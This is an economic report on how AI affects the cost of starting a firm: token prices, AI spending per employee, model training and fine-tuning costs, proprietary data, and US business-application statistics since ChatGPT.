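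The cost of finishing a task can fall faster than the price of a token. GPT-6.2 Astra is a fifth cheaper per token than its predecessor. OpenAI says the model scored 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, for less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). The rest of the saving presumably comes from fewer tokens and cheaper cached input.

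Newer models also fail less often. Fable 5.2 matched the freelancer's work on 41.3 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, compared with 17.9 percent for Fable 5.1, which cost a quarter more per token. In the earlier example of a $200 freelance job, trying AI first would have cost a founder $209 on average at the older model's success rate. At the newer model's rate, the average falls to $162, so trying AI first saves money.

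AI bills have risen even as token prices have fallen, because firms use far more tokens. The average price that Ramp's customers paid fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to $0.68 in September. It then fell another 21 percent in a month, while total spending on AI rose 1.65 percent to a new peak in October (Kharazian 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). Together, those changes imply that firms used nearly 30 percent more tokens that month.

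The price of GPT-4-level performance has fallen 98 percent since late 2022, while companies' AI bills have risen about 320 percent, according to *Ramp AI Index显示最积极采用AI的公司每月每位员工花费7500美元* (2026), a report on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. It puts the cost of a typical exchange with a system of agents at $1.20, compared with $0.04 for a simple AI workflow in 2023. These are averages for established companies, so a new firm's bill could grow much faster or hardly at all.

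### A first-year budget

Suppose a software founder takes no salary, spends $10,000 on setup and pays $2,000 a month in other costs. Each employee costs $10,000 a month. The founder can hire three people, or hire one and use AI to do the work of the other two.

| First-year cost | Three hires, no AI | One hire, $1,000 of tokens a month | One hire, $20,000 of tokens a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
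| Salaries | $360,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Tokens | $0 | $12,000 | $240,000 |
| Other costs | $24,000 | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Total | $394,000 | $166,000 | $394,000 |

With light use of AI, the firm needs $228,000 less in its first year. The saving shrinks as token spending rises and disappears at $20,000 a month, when tokens cost as much as the two salaries they replaced. Beyond that point, AI raises the firm's capital requirement unless it also increases revenue. In a bad month, though, the founder can cut token spending faster than payroll. The comparison assumes that AI does the two employees' work as well as they would and that checking it takes no extra staff.

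### What firms spend

Ramp publishes figures on its customers' AI spending, based on card and bill payments from more than 70,000 American businesses. The figures include subscriptions, coding agents, tokens and rented processors, according to TechInformed. In October 2026 the median firm spent $16.32 per employee per month, Kharazian reports. Firms in the top 10 percent spent $801, and those in the top 1 percent spent about $10,200, more than 600 times the median.

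Spending in the top group has roughly tripled since January, according to *美企前1%大戶月砸萬美元！每名員工AI支出暴增三倍* (方, 2026). But it fell 9.7 percent in August, partly because some companies made cheaper models the default for their staff, although Ramp warns that summer holidays may also explain the fall.

In the budget above, the founder and one employee who spend $20,000 a month on tokens spend $10,000 each, almost exactly the top 1 percent's rate. If they spend $1,000 a month, that is $500 each, well below the top 10 percent. At the median rate, the two would spend $33 a month in total. Most firms therefore spend far too little on tokens to cancel out the savings on staff.

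The top 1 percent are mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. They supply 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses in Ramp's data, so average spending is a poor guide to what a restaurant or a building contractor would spend. Even Ramp's median firm probably uses AI more heavily than the typical small business. In October, 56.8 percent of Ramp's customers paid for AI, while official figures show that only 8.2 percent of the smallest employer firms used it in the year to August 2025.

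Some companies spend more on tokens than on staff. The head of Mercor, a startup that recruits experts to help train AI models, said in June that the company spent more on tokens for its internal agents than on paying its employees (Bellan, 2026, *‘AI-pilled’ firms spend $7,500 per employee each month on AI*). Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, said his research team's compute also cost more than its employees, and Uber's engineers used up the company's 2026 AI budget within months (Landymore, 2026, *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*).

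Ramp doubted that such cases were common. Its *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* reported that in June the top 1 percent spent less than half an engineer's monthly salary per employee, and that few firms, if any, matched a full salary. But October's $10,200 is about 64 percent of an average American software engineer's pay of roughly $16,000 a month, and because it is a median, half of the firms in that group spent more.

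Most firms do not have agents working around the clock. According to *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian, 2026), Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8 percent in late 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card payments. Employees still appear to start and supervise most of the work, which limits how many tokens a very small team can use.

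### When customers use the model

A firm that sells an AI product also pays for the tokens its customers use, and this can matter more than its own staff's use. Suppose a firm has fixed costs of $12,000 a month and charges customers $20 a month. If each customer uses $5 of compute a month, the firm keeps $15 and needs 800 customers to cover its fixed costs. If each customer uses $15, the firm keeps $5 and needs 2,400.

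Until then, its founder has to cover the shortfall. The table assumes that the firm starts with no customers and gains 100 a month.

| Compute per customer | Kept per customer | Customers needed | First month without a loss | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $15 | 800 | 9th | $54,000 |
| $10 | $10 | 1,200 | 13th | $78,000 |
| $15 | $5 | 2,400 | 25th | $150,000 |

The same product needs almost three times as much startup capital if customers use three times as much compute. Payment delays add to the total. If customers pay a month after they use the product, a firm with 800 customers who each use $5 of compute a month has $4,000 tied up, and one with 2,400 customers who each use $15 has $36,000 tied up. Free trials also cost money. If the first firm has four free users for each paying one, and each free user uses $1 of compute a month, it keeps $11 per paying customer and needs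 about 1,100 paying customers instead of 800.

The type of product largely determines which row a firm falls into. A text chatbot would rarely reach $5, which at Opus 5.5's rates pays for almost 900 of the email exchanges described above. Voice is more expensive. OpenAI charges $0.05 a minute for its GPT-Live voice model, plus the cost of any other models or tools the product uses, so a customer who talks for 100 minutes a month costs at least $5, and one who talks for 300 minutes at least $15. Generating images and video is also comparatively expensive (Kharazian, 2026, *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*).

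Cheaper tokens reduce the shortfall only if the firm can keep its price. If the cost of compute falls from $15 to $5 per customer, but rivals with the same cheap tokens force the price down from $20 to $10, the firm still keeps $5 per customer and still needs 2,400 customers.

### Credits and subscriptions

New firms often pay less than the listed prices. Startups in the INSEAD accelerator trial received about $25,000 in credits and partner tools. If all of that were token credits, it would last more than two years at $1,000 a month but just over five weeks at $20,000 a month. Credits can also hide a product that loses money. A customer who pays $20 and uses $25 of compute looks profitable until the credits run out, and then each new customer adds to the loss.

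Subscriptions can offer an even bigger discount. Wickham cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a $200-a-month plan provides tokens worth between $2,000 and $10,000 at per-token prices. The founder and employee in the budget above could pay $400 a month for use that might cost as much as $20,000 by the token. Their first year would then cost $158,800 instead of $394,000.

Those savings depend on the supplier's rules. The plans have usage limits, are open only to individuals and small businesses, and don't normally cover the use of a model inside a product. *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic stopped covering OpenClaw, another developer's agent tool, under its subscriptions and moved those users to per-token billing. Someone who had been getting $2,000 of tokens from a $200 plan would have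 had to pay ten times as much for the same usage, without any change in the listed price.

Per-token prices mostly fell in 2026. Anthropic had planned to raise the price of Claude Sonnet 5 from $2 to $3 per million input tokens on September 1, but it cancelled the increase and made the introductory price permanent. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra each launched at 80 percent of their predecessor's price.

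### Are the prices subsidised?

Some investors and founders expect AI to become much more expensive. Vinegold (2026) argues in *Is VC subsidising your AI costs* that suppliers sell AI at a loss to win customers and that startups have budgeted for prices that can't last. Vinegold cites forecasts that per-token prices will rise 30 to 50 percent within 18 months, and urges founders to ask what would happen if their AI costs doubled or tripled. For the firm whose customers each use $5 of compute, tripling the cost would raise the number of customers it needs from 800 to 2,400.

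The argument that AI prices will rise rests largely on the suppliers' losses. In March 2026, Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* reported that OpenAI was on course to use up $14 billion in cash that year, that Microsoft reportedly sold it compute below market rates, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic would face pressure to raise prices after going public. But a company can make a profit on each token and still lose money overall, because it also has to pay for research, training and free users. Axios also reported that Anthropic's margin rose from −94 percent in 2024 to about 40 percent in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Axios' claim that suppliers lose money on every complex query.

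Wickham's estimate for Kimi K3 is more direct evidence on the price of a token. It suggests that a host can produce tokens for about $0.25 per million and sell them for $1.13, more than four times the cost of running the model. The margin could be much smaller, because the estimate leaves out staff, assumes a busy server and relies partly on calculations by Claude. The estimate also leaves out training. Companies that host Kimi K3 didn't pay to train it, but OpenAI and Anthropic have to recover what they spend on their own models.

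Closed suppliers could still try to raise their prices to pay for that training. But as long as hosts sell strong open-weight models, a large increase would push some customers to switch. A founder paying $1.32 per million tokens for Opus 5.5 could move to Kimi K3 for $1.13 or less, but would have to adapt the product and might get slightly worse results. The option to switch limits how far the cost of serving customers is likely to rise.

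Founders who rely on subscriptions have less protection. If the two-person firm above had to pay by the token for what its $200 plans now provide, its bill would rise from $400 a month to between $4,000 and $20,000. Even at $4,000, its first-year costs would rise by $43,200. Switching to a cheaper model would recover some of that, but no model in the table that is close to the leaders offers anything near the 90 percent discount needed to bring a $4,000 bill back to $400.

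## What it costs to build an AI model and obtain data

Founders who rent a model pay for its training gradually, through the price of tokens. Those who train a large general model themselves need an amount of capital that hardly any new firm needed ten years ago.

### Where a developer's money goes

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, broke down the spending of Anthropic and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The Chinese figures come from documents both companies published when they went public in January 2026. Anthropic's are Epoch's estimates from press reports, which don't separate staff pay from other costs.

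The table also splits each Chinese company's research compute between final training runs, which produce the models that customers use, and other work. The other work consists of experiments, failed runs, models that the company never releases, and synthetic data (training material generated by a model). The split applies estimates from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). These estimates cover twelve months for each company, longer than the periods in the table.

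| Cost, in millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 (estimated) | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| *Final training runs (estimated)* | – | 32 | 23 |
| *Experiments, failed runs and other research (estimated)* | – | 110 | 160 |
| Inference | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other | – | 86 | 48 |
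| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |

MiniMax spent almost $6 for each dollar of revenue, and Z.ai spent more than $11. Inference, the one large cost that grows with sales, was a small part of each company's spending. They had to pay for most of the rest whether or not anyone bought their models.

Final training runs used about 23 percent of research compute at MiniMax, 12 percent at Z.ai and 10 percent at OpenAI in 2024. At those shares, a founder would need four to ten times the cost of the final run for compute alone. The shares are rough. Excluding the Hailuo models, for example, would lower MiniMax's share to about 12 percent.

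Anthropic's costs in 2025 were higher than Epoch estimated. Anthropic disclosed an operating loss of more than $8 billion in its prospectus (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). Its revenue was nearly $4.6 billion (PYMNTS, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition*), so its costs came to more than $12 billion. Epoch started from a projected loss that left out depreciation, which may explain some of the gap.

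A newcomer might spend less on research by copying what already works. It can read published papers, study a rival's model, or train on that model's answers, a method known as distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. MiniMax devotes a relatively high share of its spending to final training runs, which would make sense if copying let it run fewer experiments. But Z.ai is also a follower, and its share is close to OpenAI's, so Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

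### Entering at the frontier

An older Epoch AI study of 45 models found that the cost of the final training run for leading models grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, counting energy and wear on chips but not the full price of buying them. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts Epoch's data up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023, or roughly a doubling every year.

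Total spending on compute has grown faster than that. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Most of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went on research, and less than a third went on serving customers, as Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

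Anthropic can now cover nearly all of its operating expenses from sales. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion against operating expenses of $17.5 billion. A new developer would have to raise the money from investors and would probably pay more for each hour of compute. Anthropic told investors that compute bought on short commitments costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year deals. It has committed about $895 billion, mostly to compute and infrastructure, and few new firms could sign contracts for even a thousandth of that.

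Some new developers have still raised very large first rounds. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati started in early 2025, raised about $2 billion that July. Periodic Labs, which builds AI for scientific research, raised $300 million in September 2025. Seed rounds usually reach $5 million at most, so these rounds were 400 and 60 times that size. The founders' own savings could not have made any difference at this scale. They had held senior posts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and investors backed them because of that record. An equally able researcher without it might face a liquidity constraint that no inheritance or home loan could relieve.

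Raising a lot of money doesn't guarantee survival either. S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026) followed 14 startups, most of them model developers, that led the field in early 2024. By 2026, nine had stalled and other firms had overtaken them. Three of the ten best-funded had gone bankrupt, lost their core staff to a larger company or shrunk to a shell. S&P Global found that investors gave very large rounds to a few leading developers and otherwise favoured specialists in fields such as law, health care and coding.

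Research spending cannot be recovered, but chips can be resold, so lenders now accept clusters of AI processors as collateral. This lets the biggest developers borrow instead of selling more shares. Governments also provide funding. South Korea has a $390 million programme for national AI companies, slightly less than MiniMax alone would spend in a year at its 2025 rate.

### The steps between renting and building

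Most founders who want something better than a standard chatbot don't need to train a frontier model. The table gives illustrative costs before launch for four routes, excluding premises, sales and other business costs. The figures use the engineer cost of $16,000 a month mentioned earlier.

| Route | What the example includes | Cost before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a rented model | 5,000 test requests and up to one month of an engineer's time | $75 to $16,000 |
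| Fine-tuning an open-weight model | 10,000 examples, 50 training runs and two months of an engineer's time | $33,000 to $340,000 |
| Training a small specialised model | Five engineers for six months, experiments and a final run | $0.6 million to $1.5 million |
| Training at the frontier | Research on Anthropic's scale | More than $10 billion a year |

With prompting, the firm writes instructions for someone else's model and may connect it to a database so that it can look up the firm's own documents. Running 5,000 test requests, each with 5,000 input and 500 output tokens, costs $75 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, at the prices in Willison (2026), *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Nearly all of the cost is labor, which a founder who writes code may do unpaid in the evenings.

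For the two middle routes, the cost of compute follows from a formula that Denain and Wu use:

cost = operations ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, with three passes through the data, would therefore take about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. On a chip that can perform 989 trillion operations a second, runs at 15 to 35 percent of that speed, and costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, this would cost between $15 and $71. Even 50 attempts would cost less than $4,000.

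Training examples can cost far more than compute. A firm that already has 10,000 good examples pays for little besides the engineer's time. Hiring experts to write that many, at half an hour each and $60 an hour, would cost $300,000.

Fine-tuning can also add a fixed monthly cost. A firm that rents a model pays only for use, but one that runs its own version on eight rented chips pays about $9,000 to $18,000 a month, however few customers it has. That could suit the firm in the earlier example with 2,400 customers who each use $15 of compute, because its token bill is $36,000 a month. The firm with 800 customers who each use $5 would pay at least twice its current bill of $4,000. Some hosts charge for tuned models by the token, which avoids the fixed cost.

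Training a small specialised model from scratch, with 3 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text, costs about $22,000 to $100,000 for the final run. If the final run accounts for 10 to 23 percent of research compute, as at the three developers above, total compute costs roughly $100,000 to $1 million. The engineers add $480,000. A founder would need an ordinary seed round to pay for this. The estimate assumes that the firm can get a trillion suitable tokens for free, and for many specialised subjects that much text doesn't exist.

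### What a cheaper entrant gives up

Firms that build on open-weight models get somewhat weaker technology than the best closed models offer. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the time since a public closed model first reached the same score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. It scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached in early September, while the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind, so the gap is larger for firms whose customers won't accept a Chinese model.

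The lag grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. Raschka compares only public models, so the lag behind closed developers' unreleased models may be larger.

How much a startup loses by using a model three months behind the newest depends on what it sells. A program that summarises medical notes doesn't become worse because a better model exists. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that two open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could already do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. But Fable 5.1, which Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly equals on Raschka's index, matched freelancers on fewer than half as many Remote Labor Index projects as Fable 5.2 did. A startup that sells finished work of that kind could lose its customers to a rival with the newer model.

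Free models make entry cheaper for firms that build on them but harder for firms that train general models. If anyone can download a model that is three months behind the leader, a new developer whose model is six months behind has little to sell, however much it spent. It has to beat the free model, which takes more money as the free model improves.

### Data that money can't buy

Some startups need data that no one sells. A firm that predicts machine failures needs records of past failures, and a factory may refuse to share them at any price. Often the firm can get these records only by first winning the factory as a customer.

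*Understanding How Startups Use AI-as-a-Service* (Impink, Sako and Seamans, 2024) summarises earlier survey rounds in which 83 percent of AI startups trained models on their customers' data. Among startups that used such data, 52 percent kept the right to reuse it, which lets them combine what they learn from existing customers and use it to serve new ones. Some startups give customers shares in return for data, so part of the cost of entry does not appear as startup capital.

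A firm's own users can also generate data. Customers correct a model's mistakes, the firm trains on the corrections, and the better product attracts more customers. *The Fundraising of AI Startups* (Zhu and Motohashi, 2024) studied 396 American AI startups, about 48 percent of which had a working prototype. It found that a prototype helped startups attract potential customers, and that having more potential customers helped them persuade investors. A founder who can afford to build an early version may therefore get both data and money sooner, and AI coding tools have made early versions much cheaper.

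The cycle favours whoever starts first, but its benefits shrink as a firm's data grows. Suppose a model's error rate halves each time its data quadruples, a common pattern in simple statistical problems. An established firm with 16,000 records has an error rate of 2.5 percent, and a newcomer with 1,000 has a rate of 10 percent. The newcomer needs 3,000 more records to halve its rate to 5 percent, while the established firm needs 48,000 more to reach 1.25 percent. A newcomer can approach the established firm's accuracy with much less data, though it may still lose customers who care about the remaining difference.

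### Do investors pay for data?

The best-known study of data and startup funding, *The Role of Data for AI Startup Growth* (2021), predates ChatGPT. Bessen, Impink and colleagues asked AI startups whether they used proprietary data, meaning data they could stop others from using, and matched the answers to records of their venture funding. They compared 150 similar startups with and without such data.

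Startups with proprietary data raised more venture capital between January 2019 and May 2020, even after allowing for age, location and earlier funding. In another test, their funding growth was 23 percentage points more likely to have sped up. The relationship was detectable among the 61 startups that called owning data a major advantage in their market, but not among 59 that didn't.

Bessen and colleagues acknowledge that well-funded startups may find it easier to get data, or that well-connected founders may attract both data and money. The sample also came mostly from a database of startups that had received funding, so it allows a comparison of how much funded startups raised but excludes people who never started a firm because they had no data.

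They doubted that compulsory data sharing would help AI startups, because data that everyone has gives no firm an advantage. That argument is about which startups investors prefer. Shared data could still let more firms open, even if each earned less.

Later case studies in *How Does AI Data Shape the Competitive Advantage of Artificial Intelligence Startups?* also found that the type of data a startup holds is central to its strategy. But the startups fell into four groups, built around clients, quality, algorithms or growth, so holding a store of data is only one way to compete.

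### Whether general models have lowered the data barrier

General models may have made much proprietary data unnecessary. Before them, a startup that wanted to sort customer complaints had to collect thousands of labelled complaints and train a model on them. Now it can describe the categories in a prompt. The developer has already paid to train the model on ordinary language from public text, and the startup pays to use it. Impink and colleagues accept that startups usually adapt an existing model because building one costs so much. But they argue that language models have made access to data more important, since rivals can all use the same model and need something else to set them apart.

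A startup needs less data to open than it did in 2019, which directly reduces the capital it needs. But it may need more data to keep competitors from copying it, and a firm that rivals copy quickly needs more capital because its revenue takes longer to cover its costs.

Synthetic data can replace some of the examples that experts would otherwise write. At Kimi K3.1 Pro's price of $10 per million output tokens, generating the 10,000 fine-tuning examples described above costs about $100 instead of $300,000, not counting the cost of checking them. *AI Essentials*, from the startup lobbying group Engine, notes that synthetic data can quickly add cases that are hard to capture in real life. It also warns of model collapse, in which a model trained only on synthetic data learns patterns that don't match the real world.

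Checking synthetic examples costs little in some subjects. A computer can run generated code or verify a calculation and discard the failures, so the examples can be plentiful and correct. There is no such test for predicting which borrowers will repay a particular lender or which of a factory's pumps will fail next month. A general model can invent a thousand plausible pump records, but they contain no information about the factory's own pumps. A startup that predicts pump failures still has to persuade a factory to share its records, and must cover its own costs while it tries.

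## What official counts of new businesses show

If AI has made firms cheaper to start, more people should be starting them. The most quoted evidence that they are comes from the Business Formation Statistics, a monthly count of US business applications that goes back to July 2004. Americans filed a record 3.23 million in the first half of 2026, according to Business Report's *America's startup boom is real, but it's not creating as many jobs*. But an application is only a request for a tax number, and few lead to a firm with employees.

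### From a tax form to a firm

A business application is a request to the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, for an employer identification number. The number is free. Firms need one to pay staff, and many people who work alone also get one. The count of applications leaves out estates, trusts and some industries, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, February 2026* (2026). It can also miss people who work for themselves and pay tax under their own social security number.

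*As more Americans start businesses, fewer are building companies* (Wink, 2026) gives the example of a home health aide who earns $20 an hour at an agency and applies for an employer identification number so that she can see private clients at weekends. She counts as a new business, although she keeps her job and plans to hire nobody. Her business needs almost no startup capital, with or without AI.

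The Census Bureau counts likely employers separately, calling them high-propensity applications. An application qualifies if it comes from a corporation, if the applicant reports hiring staff or gives a first wage date, or if the business is in certain industries, such as restaurants. Applications with a wage date form a narrower category, "planned wages". In February 2026 there were 145,918 likely employers, of which 38,235 had planned wages and 41,552 were corporations. At least 66,000 must have qualified in some other way, so the label is often a guess based on the kind of business. When the Bureau published the January figures in February 2026, it removed applications linked to internet sales from the likely employers, including from past years' figures, so older articles give higher numbers.

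These statistics count a business as formed when the applicant first owes payroll tax. The Bureau tracks how many applicants reach that point within one year and within two. In early 2026, it had actual one-year outcomes only for applications filed through December 2022. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, so those outcomes cover just one month of applicants who could have used it. At the same pace, one-year outcomes for applications filed at the end of 2026 will arrive in early 2030.

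For later applications, the Bureau publishes projections from a statistical model. The Bureau expects 27,867 of the 501,609 applications from October 2026 to become employers within a year, or about one in 18 (Nordqvist, 2026, *US business applications fell faster than projected employer startups*). Based on the February projections, allowing two years raises the number by roughly a third. If AI now lets firms put off hiring, a model based on how earlier applicants behaved could overestimate how many will become employers in that time.

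### More applications, fewer planned hires

The table gives monthly averages, with 2026 covering January to October. The data are mostly Census Bureau figures republished by FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database. The totals come from FRED's *Business Applications for the United States* for 2019 and 2020, FRED's *Business Applications* for 2021 to 2025, and a combination of FRED and the Bureau's monthly releases for 2026. The last two categories come from FRED's *High-Propensity Business Applications* and *Business Applications with Planned Wages*. The totals before 2026 predate a revision that seems to have changed the 2025 figure by about 1 percent.

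| Year | All applications | Likely employers | Planned wages | Planned wages as share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 290,000 | 110,000 | 39,900 | 14% |
| 2020 | 360,000 | 127,000 | 43,800 | 12% |
| 2021 | 451,000 | 154,000 | 53,300 | 12% |
| 2022 | 424,000 | 143,000 | 48,500 | 11% |
| 2023 | 457,000 | 153,000 | 51,600 | 11% |
| 2024 | 434,000 | 142,000 | 46,000 | 11% |
| 2025 | 468,000 | 139,000 | 41,200 | 9% |
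| 2026 | 524,000 | 147,000 | 36,000 | 7% |

Between 2019 and 2026, total applications rose 81 percent and applications from likely employers rose 34 percent, while applications with planned wages fell 10 percent. In October 2026, 34,131 applicants gave a planned date for paying wages, fewer than in any other month since the series began except March and April 2020, when the pandemic first closed businesses.

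Monthly applications for businesses unlikely to become employers grew from about 180,000 to 376,000, which accounts for 84 percent of the total increase in applications. Wink describes these as solo filings, but also reports that full-time business owners have stayed at about 6.1 percent of working Americans. Americans have filed about 32 million applications since the start of 2021, nearly as many as the 36 million firms the country had in 2022. If most of those applications had led to lasting full-time businesses, the share of full-time owners would have risen sharply. Most of them must be side businesses, replacements for firms that closed, or plans that never became businesses.

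The fall in planned wages is harder to interpret. Between July and September 2025 the monthly figure dropped by about 7,100, but the number of likely employers barely changed because about 7,000 more applications qualified in some other way. This may mean that more applicants left the wage date blank, not that fewer of them planned to hire. Projected employer firms also fell less than planned wages between February and October 2026, by about 4 percent compared with about 10 percent. However, Bowen found that some recent firms have smaller first-year teams, which is consistent with a real drop in hiring.

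### Did AI cause the boom?

Duprey (2026), in *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month*, calls AI the most likely reason that new owners are increasing faster than new employers, arguing that AI tools now do work that founders used to pay for. According to PYMNTS, Citadel Securities makes a similar case, reporting that business applications had risen 24 percent since ChatGPT's launch, with the strongest growth in the sectors most exposed to AI.

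The 24 percent matches the increase in the table from the 2022 average to the 2026 average. But by 2022 applications were already 46 percent above their 2019 level. Of the 234,000 monthly applications added since 2019, about 134,000, or 57 percent, came before ChatGPT could have had any effect.

Business applications fell when the pandemic arrived, and by early May 2020 they were about 110,000 behind the same point in 2019, according to the Penn Wharton Budget Model (2020). They then rose to 1.47 million in the third quarter, 82 percent more than a year earlier. From 2010 to 2019, applications had already been growing by about 3.9 percent a year while those with planned wages fell 11 percent, so the gap between the two was widening well before AI chatbots were available.

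Since 2022 applications have grown about 5.4 percent a year. Had they grown at the 2010s rate, they would have reached about 494,000 a month in 2026, some 30,000 fewer than the actual number. AI or other factors would have to explain that difference. The difference could understate AI's effect, because the 2022 level may have been a pandemic high that would otherwise have faded, as it seemed to be doing in 2024, when applications fell 5 percent.

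The rise since 2024 best fits an AI explanation. Applications are up 21 percent in two years, almost entirely among applicants unlikely to hire, as AI tools became far more capable. Duprey makes the rise look steeper by starting from January 2025, when Americans filed only 385,555 applications. September's total of 513,819 was a third higher than January's but only 18 percent above the 2024 average.

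Another of Duprey's explanations for the same two years is that people who have jobs but feel insecure may be setting up a second income. An index of consumer sentiment fell from 53.6 to 48.0 in the year to October 2026, while unemployment was only 4.1 percent. In the Evans–Jovanovic model, too, people become more willing to start a business when their job prospects worsen, even if the cost of opening one stays the same.

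A single industry can also move the total. In February 2026, applications fell by about 30,000 from the month before. Retail applications, which include those for online shops, fell by about 32,000, more than the total decline. The information and professional services sectors, where AI can do much of the work, accounted for only 17 percent of that month's applications. The other 83 percent could also include businesses that exist because of AI, since it can help an online shop write its product pages, but they can't be identified from the count.

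Since 2021 total applications have risen 16 percent, while applications from likely employers have fallen 4 percent. AI has not yet produced a visible boom in firms that expect to employ people. The counts don't measure how much money applicants needed, so a record month could include many people who were never short of capital. They also can't show what is happening to firms that train AI models, because a few dozen well-funded companies would be too few to notice among half a million applications.

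### What new owners say about AI

*2026 New Business Formation* (Terrazas, 2026) reports on a survey by Gusto, a payroll company, of 1,051 people who started businesses in 2025. Sixty percent had used AI to help them launch, twice the rate of two years earlier. Of those, 75 percent had used it to develop business ideas and about half for administrative or legal tasks.

Half of the new owners said AI had made starting significantly faster or less expensive. Because the answer combines speed and cost, it doesn't show how many saved money. Only 3 percent said they probably would not have started without AI. This gap would be expected if most founders could already afford to open. A cheaper start would then save most of them money and make starting possible only for the few who were just short of the money or skills.

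Seventy-eight percent of founders still needed some startup financing, according to Business Journal Daily. That figure includes their own savings, which 58 percent used, so the share who needed outside money is unclear. Thirteen percent received venture capital or funding from angel investors (wealthy people who invest their own money), up from 8 percent in 2023. The share who borrowed from family and friends fell from 15 percent to 8 percent.

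Among owners who used AI in their regular operations, 18 percent had venture or angel investors, compared with 9 percent of other owners. This doesn't show that AI attracted the money, because 46 percent of new firms in the information sector had such backing, and software founders are likely to use AI whether or not investors care. The sample also probably leans towards ambitious firms. Brummet and Johnson's broader survey found that only 4 percent of owners who had needed startup funds received venture capital, though that figure excludes angel investors.

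The survey offers little evidence that AI explains the fall in planned hiring. Owners who did not plan to hire in 2026 mostly blamed uncertain demand and costs, and they mentioned other kinds of technology more often than AI. Their reasons for starting a business fit Duprey's point about insecurity better. Building financial stability or a future asset motivated 51 percent, up from 42 percent a year earlier, overtaking the wish to be one's own boss.

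Gusto's *A gender gap is emerging at the frontier of AI-enabled entrepreneurship* (2026) uses the 3 percent answer to estimate that about 174,000 businesses started in 2025 would very likely not have existed without AI. That is about 3 percent of the year's 5.6 million applications, so the estimate appears to treat every application as a business. The Census Bureau projects that a year's applications will produce roughly 350,000 employer firms, and 3 percent of those would be about 10,000.

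Either figure rests on the answers of around 30 people, and sampling error alone could put the true share anywhere from 2 to 4 percent. Those people were also guessing about AI's effect on their decision. Without it, some founders who credit AI might still have opened six months later, and some who don't might have given up during the paperwork. The survey also can't count businesses that never opened because AI had made their market too crowded. Economists have started to get around these problems by comparing business applications in industries that are more and less exposed to AI.

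## What studies of firm entry after ChatGPT find

To separate AI's effect from other changes since 2022, economists compare industries, places or people that AI affects a lot with others that it affects less. Most use difference-in-differences, with ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as the event. Suppose the number of new firms per year rose from 1,000 before the release to 1,300 after it in a heavily affected industry, and from 1,000 to 1,100 in a less affected one. The method assumes that without AI, the number in the first industry would also have risen 10 percent, so the other 20 points, or 200 firms a year, are attributed to AI.

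That estimate is right only if both industries would otherwise have grown at the same rate. If remote work would have made the exposed industry grow 20 percent anyway, AI's effect is half as large as it looks. People who switch industries also distort the result. If 50 people open accounting practices instead of restaurants, the accounting industry gains 50 firms and the restaurant industry loses 50. This accounts for 100 of the apparent 200 extra firms, even though the total number of firms is unchanged. The method also misses any effect that AI has on both industries equally.

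### American industries

In *Prompted to Start*, Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) counted new single-location firms in a commercial database from 2020 to 2024, across 286 narrow industries. They measured an industry's AI exposure by how often people brought its typical tasks to Anthropic's Claude in December 2024. After 2022, the number of new firms grew about 20 percent more in the more exposed half of industries than in the other half.

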